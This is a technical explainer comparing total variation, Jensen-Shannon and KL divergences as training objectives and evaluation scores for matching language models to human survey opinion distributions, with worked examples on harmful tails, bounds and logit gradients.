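# Total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance as objectives and scores for matching human opinion distributions

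## Opinion distributions and the measures of mismatch

An opinion distribution is the share of a population that chooses each answer to a question, for example 60% agree, 30% unsure and 10% disagree. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also give each possible answer with some probability. Researchers compare these probabilities with the human shares, and some train models to match them more closely. Both tasks require a measure of mismatch, a formula that turns two lists of shares into one number. The standard measure in training is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Total variation and the Jensen-Shannon distance are the common alternatives when people want a score that has a fixed maximum and stays the same when the two lists are swapped. All three measures are zero only when the lists are identical, but they differ, sometimes greatly, in how heavily they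 penalize a mismatch.

### A population's answers as a target

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the aim of matching human opinion distributions distributional pluralism. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where x is the question, y an answer, g the group of people, and M and H stand for model and humans. Every use of this condition needs to specify g, because a national average and the average for one age group are different targets even if both come from the same survey.

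Under other kinds of pluralism, a model can lay out the whole range of reasonable views in one reply, or take a particular perspective on request, without matching the proportions of people who hold each view. Those proportions matter when someone uses a model to pilot a questionnaire or simulate a population, but much less in customer support, where Sorensen and colleagues say distributional pluralism may be undesirable.

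Polls and censuses are the obvious source of targets, since they fix the answer options in advance and report a share for each. But polls also record people's prejudices about each other. Suppose a poll asks whether respondents would mind having a neighbour of another religion, and 60% would not mind, 30% have no view and 10% would mind. The target is then (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and a model that meets the definition by matching it perfectly will voice the prejudice in one answer out of ten. Sorensen and colleagues list this as a limitation of matching opinion distributions, and suggest that a window of reasonable answers might mitigate it. The harmful tail of the distribution is the set of answers that few people give and that would do harm if a model voiced them.

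### From logits to shares

A language model reads a text and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The vocabulary is large: between 33,000 and 152,000 tokens in the models examined in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities q by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

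q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A researcher can put a survey question to a model by labeling the options A, B and C, reading the logits of those three letters, and applying the softmax to them alone. Logits of 0.916, 0.405 and 0 exponentiate to about 2.5, 1.5 and 1. These sum to 5, so the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The shares depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them.

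The softmax gives every option some probability, however small, because an exponential is never zero. On a single question, it can match any set of positive shares exactly if each logit is the logarithm of the desired share. Matching every question is harder because the same weights have to produce the logits for all of them.

A researcher can get q by reading the probabilities of the answer letters, by sampling many answers and counting them, or by asking the model to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating the results as interchangeable. For instance, a rare option can easily have a count of zero among sampled answers even though its softmax probability is above zero.

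### The measures, worked on one question

Let the human shares be p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), as in the neighbour poll, and let the model's shares be q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The model gives the prejudiced answer twice as often as people do. All logarithms are natural unless stated otherwise.

**Forward KL** averages the log-ratio of the two shares, weighting each option by how many people choose it:

KL(p||q) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.1094 + 0 − 0.0693 = 0.0401

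Ordinary language-model training in effect minimises forward KL, because its cross-entropy loss equals forward KL plus the entropy of p, which the model cannot change. Sorensen and colleagues therefore expect training on more text from a population to help a model reproduce that population's proportions.

**Reverse KL** swaps the roles and weights each option by how often the model gives it:

KL(q||p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.0912 + 0 + 0.1386 = 0.0475

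Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers people approve of and penalises it for drifting from its starting point. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) explains that this amounts to minimising reverse KL from an implicit target distribution.

**Total variation (TV)** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

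TV = ½ (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1

A TV of 0.1 means that one tenth of the model's answers would have to move to another option to match the human distribution exactly. TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any event, which is how *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) defines it. For a survey question, an event is any group of answers, so a TV of 0.1 guarantees that the model's share for any group is within ten percentage points of the human share. TV also determines how well a judge can tell the model from a person by a single answer. If a fair coin decides which of them answers, the best possible judge identifies the source with probability ½ + TV/2, here 55%, which follows from a formula in *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021).

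**The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD)** compares both lists with their midpoint m = (0.55, 0.3, 0.15) and averages the results:

JSD = ½ KL(p||m) + ½ KL(q||m) = ½ (0.0117 + 0.0099) = 0.0108

In the same guessing game, the JSD is the amount of information that one answer carries about who gave it. Here it is 0.0155 bits (using base-2 logarithms), whereas identifying who gave the answer with certainty would take one bit.

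**The Jensen-Shannon distance (JS distance)** is the square root of the JSD, here 0.1038.

The usual citation for the JSD is Lin's 1991 paper *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, but Corander and colleagues trace the quantity to Sibson, who called it the information radius in 1969.

Papers report four different quantities as "Jensen-Shannon", and these can give different values for the same two lists. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.0108 and the distance 0.1038; in base 2 they are 0.0155 and 0.1247. *AdaSD* (2025) gives the divergence an upper bound of 1, which is correct in base 2, while others give ln 2, the bound for natural logarithms. The standard function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns the distance and lets the user choose the base. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), an early comparison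 of model probabilities with the judgements of 100 people per item, abbreviates the distance as "JSD", which most authors use for the divergence. Definitions of TV also vary. Corander and colleagues omit the factor of one half, which doubles the value.

### Bounded, symmetric, metric

A measure is bounded if it has a finite maximum. TV has a maximum of 1 and the JSD has a maximum of ln 2, about 0.693, and both reach it only if people and model have no answer in common. KL is unbounded. Forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. It stays finite in training because the softmax never outputs an exact zero, though it can grow very large. Reverse KL is infinite if the model gives any probability to an answer that nobody chose, which a softmax always does. The JSD stays finite in both cases because the midpoint m is above zero wherever p or q is.

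A measure is symmetric if swapping p and q leaves it unchanged. TV, the JSD and the JS distance are symmetric. KL is not, and its two directions gave 0.0401 and 0.0475 in the example above. Symmetry is convenient in a score, but it does not by itself make a measure a better objective. In opinion matching, one distribution is the target and the other is being corrected, so an error in one direction may matter more than an error in the other.

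A metric is a measure of distance that is zero only between identical points, is symmetric, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the total distance by way of a third. TV is a metric, but the JSD violates the triangle inequality. Suppose everyone in one town answers yes to a question, everyone in a second town answers no, and a third town splits evenly. The JSD between the two unanimous towns is 0.693. The JSD between either of them and the divided town is 0.216, so the total by way of the divided town is 0.432, which is less than the direct distance. With square roots, the direct distance is 0.833 and the total by way of the divided town is 0.929, which satisfies the inequality.

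Briët, Harremoës and Topsøe (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, credit Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, with the proof that the square root of the JSD is always a metric. KL, TV and the JSD are all f-divergences, which have the form Σ q_i f(p_i/q_i), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. For forward KL f(t) is t ln t, for reverse KL it is −ln t, and for TV it is ½|t − 1|. Corander and colleagues note that TV is, up to a constant factor, the only f-divergence that is itself a metric, without taking a square root.

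### How tightly each measure limits the others

Since all the measures compare the same two lists, none can move entirely on its own. Pinsker's inequality ties TV to KL:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

According to *On Pinsker's Type Inequalities and Csiszar's f-divergences*, Csiszár and Kemperman each proved Pinsker's inequality independently, building on earlier work by Pinsker and others. It guarantees that TV is small when KL is small, and it holds for KL in either direction. In the worked example, the forward KL of 0.0401 guarantees a TV of at most 0.142, and the true value is 0.1. Because TV is the worst-case gap over all groups of answers, the inequality turns a training loss into a bound on the error for every group. To guarantee that no group is off by more than one percentage point, forward KL has to fall to 0.0002. Once KL passes 2, the inequality gives no information, because TV cannot exceed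 1.

A small TV does not guarantee a small forward KL. If the model's shares were (0.7, 0.3, 0) instead, TV would still be 0.1, but forward KL would be infinite.

TV and the JSD limit each other from both sides:

TV²/2 ≤ JSD ≤ TV × ln 2

The left half means that a small JSD implies a small TV, and the right half means the converse. A sequence of models that approaches the human shares by one measure therefore also approaches them by the other. But the JSD can vary widely at a given TV, and Briët and colleagues worked out which pairs of distributions give the extremes. At a TV of 0.1, the JSD is smallest, at 0.0050, when the disagreement falls on answers that both sides give often, such as 55/45 against 45/55. It is largest, at 0.0693, when people and model agree on 90% of the probability and put the remaining tenth on different answers, each of which the other side never gives. The largest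 value is almost fourteen times the smallest, and the ratio grows as TV shrinks, to about 139 at a TV of 0.01.

So the inequalities settle which measures go to zero together, and leave open how they rank two imperfect models. With people at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and natural logarithms throughout:

| Model's shares | Forward KL | Reverse KL | TV | JSD | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.0401 | 0.0475 | 0.10 | 0.0108 | 0.104 |
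| (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) | 0.0510 | 0.0530 | 0.15 | 0.0129 | 0.114 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | infinite | 0.1079 | 0.10 | 0.0366 | 0.191 |

The model with shares (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) has the worst TV of the three, but the model that never gives the rarest answer is the worst in every other column.

### Why the measures share an optimum, and when they part

Every measure in the table is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. An f-divergence, Σ q_i f(p_i/q_i), is the average of f over the ratios p_i/q_i, weighted by q_i. The average of a convex function is at least the function of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average ratio is Σ p_i = 1, so the divergence is at least f(1) = 0. For all the f-divergences here, f bends or has a kink at 1, so the divergence is zero only when q = p. The JS distance is the square root of the JS divergence, so it has the same optimum.

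A model with enough freedom, enough training and exact targets would therefore learn the same distribution whichever measure it minimised. Go and colleagues make this point but note that it can fail in practice, because the model may be unable to represent the target and some measures may be easier to minimise by gradient descent than others.

When a model cannot fit every question, the best prediction can depend heavily on which measure is minimised. Suppose 10% of people say yes to each of two survey questions and 70% say yes to a third, but the model cannot tell the questions apart and must predict the same share of yes for all three. Minimising average forward KL gives the mean, 0.30, which follows from the compensation identity used by Briët and colleagues. Minimising average JSD gives about 0.26, and minimising average reverse KL gives about 0.23. Minimising average TV gives 0.10, which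 fits the first two questions exactly and is unaffected by the third.

The best compromise under the JS distance is also 0.10. By the triangle inequality, under any metric, moving away from a value that fits at least half the questions adds at least as much distance on those questions as it can remove on the rest. Taking the square root before averaging therefore moves the best compromise from 0.26 to 0.10, so the divergence and the distance should be treated as different objectives.

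Work on speculative decoding suggests that the choice of measure matters in real training. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. The expected acceptance rate for a token is exactly 1 − TV, so minimising TV maximises it. *DistillSpec* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) compared forward KL, reverse KL, the JSD and TV as losses for training the small model, and TV did not consistently give the best results. The best loss depended on the task and on how the models chose their tokens. Survey noise cannot explain this result, because the target was the large model's probabilities, which can be computed exactly.

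Published opinion shares are estimates from finite samples, so a model that matched the population's true shares exactly would still show a mismatch above zero. The measures respond differently to this sampling error, but the difference between JSD and forward KL fades if the model family contains the true distribution and the number of respondents keeps growing. Corander and colleagues proved that minimising the JSD then becomes equivalent to maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising forward KL from the observed shares.

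## What each measure charges for errors on a small harmful tail

Suppose people give harmful answers to a question at a total rate of e, and a model gives them at a rate of d. Suppose also that the model gets everything else right, so the harmless answers keep their proportions to each other, and so do the harmful ones. Every option in the tail then has the same ratio of human to model share, e/d, and every option outside it has the ratio (1 − e)/(1 − d). The mismatch depends on two numbers only, and the measures become:

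TV = |d − e|

Forward KL = e ln(e/d) + (1 − e) ln((1 − e)/(1 − d))

Reverse KL = d ln(d/e) + (1 − d) ln((1 − d)/(1 − e))

JSD = H(m) − ½H(e) − ½H(d), where m = (e + d)/2 and H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

These are the lowest possible values for a tail rate of d. Sason (2018), in *On f-Divergences*, notes that all f-divergences obey the data-processing inequality, which implies that merging answer options can never increase a divergence. Merging all the options into "harmful" and "harmless" gives exactly the formulas above, so a model that also distorts the other proportions has at least this much mismatch.

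The table shows each measure's penalty when 2% of people give harmful answers. The Jensen-Shannon columns use base-2 logarithms and the KL columns use natural logarithms, so multiplying a JSD by 0.693 converts it to the same units as KL.

| Model's tail rate | TV | JSD (base 2) | JS distance (base 2) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.0101 | 0.100 | infinite | 0.0202 |
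| 0.01% | 0.0199 | 0.0097 | 0.098 | 0.0863 | 0.0196 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0012 | 0.035 | 0.0039 | 0.0031 |
| 4% | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 0.0063 | 0.0079 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.0222 | 0.149 | 0.0513 | 0.0843 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.0682 | 0.261 | 0.1528 | 0.2982 |

### A model that never voices the tail

The first row shows a model that has dropped the tail completely. Its penalties follow from Sason's general formula, which splits any f-divergence into a sum over the answers that both people and the model give, plus a fixed penalty per unit of probability on answers that only one of them gives. For answers that only people give, this fixed penalty is infinite under forward KL, ½ under TV, half a bit under the JSD, and zero under reverse KL.

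The missing answers themselves add nothing to reverse KL. Its value of 0.0202 comes entirely from the harmless answers, which are all slightly too common because they absorb the missing 2%. The missing and harmless answers each contribute half of the TV. Nearly all of the JSD comes from the missing answers, so dropping a tail of size e gives a JSD of about e/2 in base 2 and a JS distance of about √(e/2). The distance shrinks slowly as the tail gets rarer, from 0.10 for a 2% tail to 0.07 for a 1% tail and 0.02 for a 0.1% tail.

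With a softmax, forward KL stays finite and grows only slowly toward infinity as the model's tail rate falls. Each tenfold drop in that rate adds about e ln 10, here 0.046. Forward KL is 0.086 for a model that gives the harmful answers one time in ten thousand, and 0.178 for a model that gives them one time in a million. Forward KL therefore roughly doubles between two models that most users could not tell apart, while the JSD rises only from 0.0097 to 0.0101 in base 2.

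### A model that voices it five times too often

Now suppose the model gives the harmful answers 10% of the time, while 2% of people do. Comparing this with a harmless error of the same size shows whether the measures treat it as serious. If the other 98% of people split evenly between two popular answers, the target is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). A second model gives the harmful answers at the right rate but moves 8 percentage points from one popular answer to the other, so its shares are (0.57, 0.41, 0.02).

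| Error | TV | JSD (base 2) | JS distance (base 2) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail rises from 2% to 10% | 0.08 | 0.0222 | 0.149 | 0.0513 | 0.0843 |
| 8 points move between popular answers | 0.08 | 0.0047 | 0.069 | 0.0132 | 0.0131 |
| Ratio of the two | 1 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 6.4 |

TV is the same for both models. Every other measure is higher for the model with too many harmful answers, by a factor of about four to six for the divergences and about two for the JS distance, which is smaller because the distance is a square root. For a given TV, moving probability between popular answers gives close to the lowest possible JSD. The JSD in the table is only 3% above the minimum for a TV of 0.08.

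### Why errors on rare answers cost more, and where the JSD levels off

When the two distributions are close, all smooth f-divergences are nearly proportional to one another. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, derives this from a second-order expansion. The common quantity is chi-squared, the sum of squared errors with each one divided by the share it applies to:

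χ² = Σ (p_i − q_i)²/p_i

KL ≈ χ²/2 in either direction, and JSD ≈ χ²/8 (natural logarithms)

Dividing by p_i gives errors on rare answers more weight. An error of 0.08 on an answer with a share of 0.49 adds 0.0064/0.49 = 0.013 to chi-squared, but the same error on an answer with a share of 0.02 adds 0.32. TV does not divide by p_i, and the expansion does not apply to it because its f has a kink at 1.

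For the harmless error, the approximation is within 2% of the true values, but for the tail error it is far too high. Chi-squared is 0.327, which would put KL at 0.163 and the JSD at 0.041 (natural logarithms), whereas the true values are 0.051 for forward KL, 0.084 for reverse KL and 0.015 for the JSD. According to *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015), KL is half of chi-squared only in the limit where the ratio between the two shares goes to 1 for every answer. Here the model gives the tail answer five times too often, so the ratio is far from 1. The approximation correctly gives tail errors a larger penalty, but it overstates how much larger.

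A different formula follows the JSD better over the whole range. *On Relations Between Tight Bounds for Symmetric f-Divergences and Binary Divergences* (2022) bounds the JSD from below by the triangular discrimination, which divides each squared error by the sum of the two shares:

JSD ≥ ¼ Σ (p_i − q_i)²/(p_i + q_i)

The JSD is also never more than 0.35 times this sum, so the sum describes its shape well. For a small tail, the main term is (d − e)²/(d + e). When d is close to e, this is about (d − e)²/(2e), so doubling a small error quadruples the penalty. When d is much larger than e, the penalty is roughly proportional to d, because the denominator grows too. When d is below e, the term is at most e, which it reaches when d is zero.

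The JSD therefore limits the penalty in two ways. If the model gives tail answers too rarely, the total penalty is at most about half the tail's size in base 2. If it gives them too often, the total keeps rising, but the penalty for each further percentage point is limited. For small rates, the slope of the JSD as the model's rate d rises above the human rate e is about ½ ln(2d/(d + e)), which starts at zero and approaches ½ ln 2, or half a bit. At d = 5e it is about three quarters of that limit. The slope of reverse KL is about ln(d/e), which grows without limit. The slope of forward KL is about 1 − e/d, which never exceeds 1 while the rates are small. Forward KL thus penalizes a model heavily for giving tail answers too rarely and fairly mildly for giving them too often. It gives the same 0.051 to a model that gives them five times too often and to one that gives them 34 times too rarely.

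People sometimes call both TV and the JSD "insensitive to the tail", but in different senses. A one-point error has the same effect on TV whether it falls on an answer that half the population gives or on one that almost nobody gives. The JSD gives more weight to errors on rare answers, and it becomes insensitive only when the ratio between an answer's predicted and actual shares is large.

### What total variation guarantees about harm

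TV's indifference to which answers are wrong has an advantage. Since TV is the largest gap on any group of answers, it also limits the gap on the harmful ones:

model's rate of harm ≤ population's rate of harm + TV

The bound holds for every set of answers at once, so nobody has to decide in advance which answers are harmful. It also holds if a classifier or a human judge labels the answers afterwards, provided the labels depend only on the answer and not on who gave it. In the example above, the bound holds with equality, since 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10.

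The guarantee also applies to scores, because the average of any bounded quantity differs between two distributions by at most TV times the quantity's range. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026), a paper on decisions under uncertain forecasts, uses this general form. If reviewers rate the severity of each answer from 0 to 10, a TV of 0.08 means that the model's average severity is at most 0.8 above the population's.

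For a rare harm, however, a bound in percentage points is weak. If 1% of people give a harmful answer and a model's TV is 0.2, the model's rate could be anything from zero to 21%. A TV of 0.2 may not be unusual. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports a mean JSD of 0.090 for Claude Haiku 4.5 when it gave single answers to questions from the US General Social Survey. That implies a mean TV between 0.09 and 0.42, whether the logarithms are natural or base 2.

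Other measures can give tighter guarantees for the same model. Suppose people's shares are (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) and the model's are (0.695, 0.295, 0.01). The model has the tail exactly right, and all of its TV of 0.2 comes from the popular answers. Someone who knows only the score and the human tail rate can work out the highest tail rate that would be consistent with it:

| Measure | Model's score | Highest tail rate consistent with it |
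|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.20 | 21% |
| Forward KL | 0.088 | 11.7% |
| JSD (base 2) | 0.031 | 9.6% |
| Reverse KL | 0.083 | 7.3% |

The KL and Jensen-Shannon scores are more informative because a large excess on a rare answer would have raised them above the values the model received. But even the tightest of these bounds allows the model to give tail answers seven times too often. To guarantee that a 1% tail no more than doubles, TV has to be at most 0.01, or the JSD at most 0.0012 in base 2. On the same survey, Haiku 4.5 had its lowest mean JSD when it stated a whole distribution for each question, but that was still 0.011, roughly ten times too high. An evaluator who cares about a rare harm will usually learn more by measuring its rate directly than by inferring it from an overall score.

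### Does a bounded measure make it cheap to drop harmful answers?

Bounded measures respond weakly to errors on a small tail, which can be read as a strength or a weakness. On the favourable reading, developers can train a model to match public opinion and still have it refuse to voice open prejudice, with little effect on its score.

Researchers have long valued the property behind this reading for other reasons. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, measured how far the predicted behaviour of simulated agents shifted after a surprise, and chose the JSD because KL is highly sensitive to outcomes that one distribution gives very little probability. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* makes the same choice for comparing next-token probabilities, where a token can be likely under one prompt and almost impossible under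 another. In both cases the near-zeros were a nuisance, but in opinion matching a near-zero may reflect a deliberate decision about what the model should not say, or a failure to represent some people.

The reading holds for TV. Dropping a 2% tail costs 0.02, the same as any other two-point error.

Dropping a 2% tail gives a JSD of 0.0101, which looks small on a scale that runs to 1. But it is 34 times the JSD from moving two percentage points between popular answers, and about the same as the JSD from moving 12. Whether that matters to a developer depends on how good the model is otherwise. A model with a mean JSD of 0.011 could hardly be dropping a 2% tail on every question, because the dropped tails would account for most of the score (nearly all of it if the logarithms are base 2). At a mean JSD of 0.090, they would account for only about a tenth.

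This dependence is even stronger for the JS distance, because the square root makes the same increase in JSD add more to the distance when the JSD is small. If a model is perfect apart from the missing tail, its distance is 0.10 in base 2. If its other errors already give a JSD of 0.09, its distance is 0.30, and dropping the tail raises it to only about 0.32.

The penalty for dropping a small harmful tail depends on how a measure behaves as the model's share goes to zero, so boundedness alone does not explain it. Reverse KL is unbounded, yet its penalty for a dropped tail is only 0.020 because it gives no weight to answers that the model never gives. Of the measures here, only forward KL grows without limit as the model's share goes to zero. Even then, a developer can nearly eliminate the tail for a finite penalty. At one harmful answer in ten thousand, forward KL is 0.086, about as much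 as for moving 20 points between popular answers, which is serious but not prohibitive. Evaluators who want to avoid infinite scores can also add a little probability to every option, and the amount added then sets the maximum penalty for a dropped tail. Rabinowitz and colleagues considered this approach and rejected it because the amount is arbitrary.

### Does it let a model over-produce them?

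One objection to bounded measures is that they barely penalise a model that gives harmful answers too often. A model that gives these answers five times as often as people do has a JSD of 0.022 in base 2. Some benchmarks report similarity as 1 − JSD, which would give this model a score of 0.978.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) provides some evidence that this happens with real survey answers. The researchers had six language models simulate a published survey of 20 practitioners in security operations centres, then scored the resulting distributions by 1 − JSD and by 1/(1 + χ²). Agreement with the humans looked high on the first score and much lower on the second, which also ranked the models differently. The researchers attribute the gap to the models giving rare options too much probability, an error that chi-squared penalises heavily.

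In the worked example, the model that scores 0.978 by 1 − JSD scores only 0.754 by 1/(1 + χ²). The two scores use different scales, so a lower number on one does not by itself show that the other failed to detect an error. Part of the gap could also come from the small sample. With 20 respondents, an option that 2% of practitioners would choose will most often have a count of zero, and chi-squared is infinite if the model gives any probability to an option with a human share of zero. The options in that survey were rare but not harmful, so the study supports the general point about rare answers but does not measure how often models voice prejudice.

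The JSD penalises over-producing the tail 4.7 times as heavily as an equally large harmless error, while forward KL, the standard training loss, penalises it only 3.9 times as heavily. Shannon's analysis explains the order. After rescaling so that all the divergences agree on small errors, the curvature of the JSD's function f is the harmonic mean of the curvatures for forward and reverse KL, so it always lies between them. Where the model gives an answer too often, reverse KL has the highest curvature and forward KL the lowest. Replacing forward KL with the JSD therefore raises the relative penalty for over-producing harmful answers and lowers it for under-producing them. The unfavourable reading is right about TV, and right that the JSD's raw numbers look reassuring, but its criticism of the JSD applies to forward KL at least as much.

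A more basic problem is that a single score does not show the direction of the error. If 2% of people give answers in the harmful tail, a model that never gives such answers has a JSD of 0.0101 in base 2, and so does a model that gives them 6.7% of the time. Under TV, a model that gives them 4% of the time scores the same as one that never does. In these cases, neither measure can distinguish a model that is more careful than the public from one that is more prejudiced.

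Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested whether rewording prompts could reduce language models' bias towards socially approved answers. They simulated 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies with three models and confirmed that the models had this bias. Because JSD can fall for reasons unrelated to the bias, they added a signed desirability gap, which shows whether a model leans towards or away from the approved answers. They counted a rewording as a success on a question only if the gap was positive to begin with and both the gap and the JSD fell. Rewording the questions neutrally and in the third person improved overall alignment for two of the three models, but most of these average effects did not generalise beyond the questions tested.

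### Harmless minority views

Both readings assume that the rare answers are harmful, but the formulas contain no term for harm. Swapping the options' labels changes none of the measures, as long as the shares keep their positions in both lists. If a developer drops a prejudiced view held by 2% of people, the JSD is 0.0101, and it is the same if the developer drops the view of a 2% religious or political minority.

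The labels used by Chapala and colleagues show how easily legitimate opinion can be confused with prejudice. One of their questions asks whether the government should spend more, less or the same on helping people pay for health insurance. They label "increase" as the socially desirable answer and "decrease" as the undesirable one, although wanting lower spending is an ordinary political position. On every question where they could assign a direction, the desirable end was also the more left-leaning one. They say their labels describe social pressure, not a moral standard. A model that avoided all the "undesirable" answers would leave out legitimate opinions along with any prejudice, and its JSD would not show which it had left out.

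There is evidence that models lose minority answers without anyone intending it. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) calls this majority-default collapse, in which a model puts most of its probability on one option even though many people choose others. In GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from many countries, 56.8% of question-country pairs have no answer with more than 60% support. On such pairs, a directly prompted model gave the alternatives too little probability, and so did Modular Pluralism, a method that combines several specialised models. To measure this loss, the paper reports a separate TailJSD, computed over all options except the most popular one. This keeps the leading answer from dominating the score, but the score still pools harmless and harmful answers and doesn't show whether the model gave them too much or too little probability.

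Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting an overall measure together with separate checks for missing answers and for behaviour on the minority tail. For harmful answers, the most direct check is to publish e and d for a set of options that people have labelled as harmful, along with the same two rates for minority views that the model is supposed to keep. None of these measures can distinguish harmful answers from those minority views, so a developer who wants the two treated differently during training has to build the difference into the target, for example by removing the harmful answers, or add a separate penalty.

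## The gradients each measure sends to the model

A model learns from the slope of a penalty, which can be close to zero even when the penalty is large. As the probability a model gives a rare answer approaches zero, forward KL keeps rising but the JSD levels off, so training with the JSD does little to raise that probability.

The gradient of a loss with respect to a logit is how fast the loss rises as that logit rises. Applied directly to the logits, gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each one a small step against its gradient, so an option becomes more common if its gradient is negative and rarer if it is positive. Real training adjusts the network's weights, but the choice of loss affects them only through the logit gradients.

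### Deriving the gradients

Raising one logit changes every share, because the shares have to sum to one. Samarin, Krutikov and colleagues (2026), in *LK Losses*, start from the derivative of the softmax:

∂q_j/∂z_i = q_j (δ_ij − q_i), where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise

Let g_i be the slope of a loss D with respect to the share q_i, with the other shares held fixed. The chain rule then gives

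∂D/∂z_i = Σ_j g_j q_j (δ_ij − q_i) = q_i (g_i − Σ_j q_j g_j)

The gradient for an option's logit is the option's share multiplied by the difference between its slope, g_i, and the average slope under q. These gradients sum to zero across the options. To get the gradient for a particular measure, we only need to find g_i.

**Forward KL.** Only the term −Σ p_j ln q_j depends on the model, so g_i = −p_i/q_i, and the average slope is −1. The share q_i cancels:

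∂KL(p||q)/∂z_i = q_i − p_i

**Reverse KL.** Here g_i = ln(q_i/p_i) + 1, and the average slope is KL(q||p) + 1:

∂KL(q||p)/∂z_i = q_i (ln(q_i/p_i) − KL(q||p))

**TV.** The slope s_i is +½ if the model gives the option too often and −½ if it gives it too rarely:

∂TV/∂z_i = q_i (s_i − Σ_j q_j s_j)

The gradient of total variation with respect to option i's logit is q_i(1 − Q) if the model gives that option too often and −q_i Q otherwise, where Q is the model's total share for all the options it gives too often. The size of the error, q_i − p_i, does not appear in the formula.

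**JSD.** The model's share also enters through the midpoint m. Differentiating both terms gives g_i = ½ ln(q_i/m_i) + ½ − (p_i + q_i)/(4m_i). Since p_i + q_i = 2m_i, the last two terms cancel:

∂JSD/∂z_i = ½ q_i (ln(q_i/m_i) − KL(q||m))

**JS distance.** The derivative of a square root gives the JSD gradient divided by twice the distance.

A general theorem from Go and colleagues leads to the same four formulas for the f-divergences, except that their Jensen-Shannon gradient is twice as large because they define the divergence as twice the JSD used here.

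Forward KL goes to infinity as the model's probability for an answer people chose goes to zero, but its gradient with respect to each logit always lies between −1 and 1. The logit gradient of reverse KL has no such limit, because it contains ln(q_i/p_i), which grows without bound as the human share p_i goes to zero.

### A lost answer and an excess

Suppose 10% of people hold a view that the model gives only 0.1% of the time. On another question, 2% of people give a harmful answer and the model gives it 10% of the time. In both cases the other options keep their proportions to each other. With natural logarithms, the gradients on the two answers are:

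| Measure | Lost view (p = 0.10, q = 0.001) | Excess (p = 0.02, q = 0.10) | Excess relative to lost view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.099 | 0.080 | 0.8 |
| Reverse KL | −0.0047 | 0.153 | 32 |
| TV | −0.0010 | 0.090 | 90 |
| JSD | −0.0020 | 0.025 | 13 |
| JS distance | −0.0054 | 0.100 | 19 |

The last column matters most because a higher learning rate (the size of each training step) can make up for gradients that are small everywhere but cannot change how strongly they correct one error relative to the other. Forward KL corrects both errors at about the same rate. TV's gradient is slightly stronger than forward KL's on the excess and about a hundred times weaker on the lost view.

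Every gradient is multiplied by q_i, the probability the model gives to answer i. When the model gives almost no probability to an answer that people choose, the gradient for that answer nearly vanishes unless the measure's slope grows as fast as q_i shrinks. Forward KL's slope, −p_i/q_i, grows this fast. The slopes of reverse KL and the JSD grow only logarithmically, and TV's is always ½ in size. Reverse KL therefore gives such an answer almost no gradient, like TV and the JSD, which are bounded.

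A small gradient also stays small for a while, because it can't grow until the share does. The next table shows roughly how many steps gradient descent takes on a two-option question if it adjusts the logits directly with a learning rate of 1.

| Measure | Raising a share from 0.1% to 5% (people: 10%) | Lowering a share from 10% to 3% (people: 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 23 | 22 |
| Reverse KL | 140 | 15 |
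| TV | 500 | 13 |
| JSD | 370 | 80 |

Multiplying the JSD by four puts it on the same scale as KL for small errors and cuts its figures to about 90 and 20. The scaled JSD removes the excess about as quickly as forward KL but still takes four times as long to restore the lost view.

Further training with TV will therefore do little to restore either open prejudice that a developer has removed or a harmless minority view that the model has lost by accident.

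### Close to a match

When the model's shares are nearly right, forward KL's gradient is nearly zero, so the steps shrink as the error does. TV's gradient can stay large. In the neighbour poll, the human shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Suppose the model's first share is off by 0.001 and the other two shares offset the error equally. If the first share is 0.601, its gradient is 0.001 under forward KL and 0.240 under TV. If it is 0.599, the gradients are −0.001 and −0.240.

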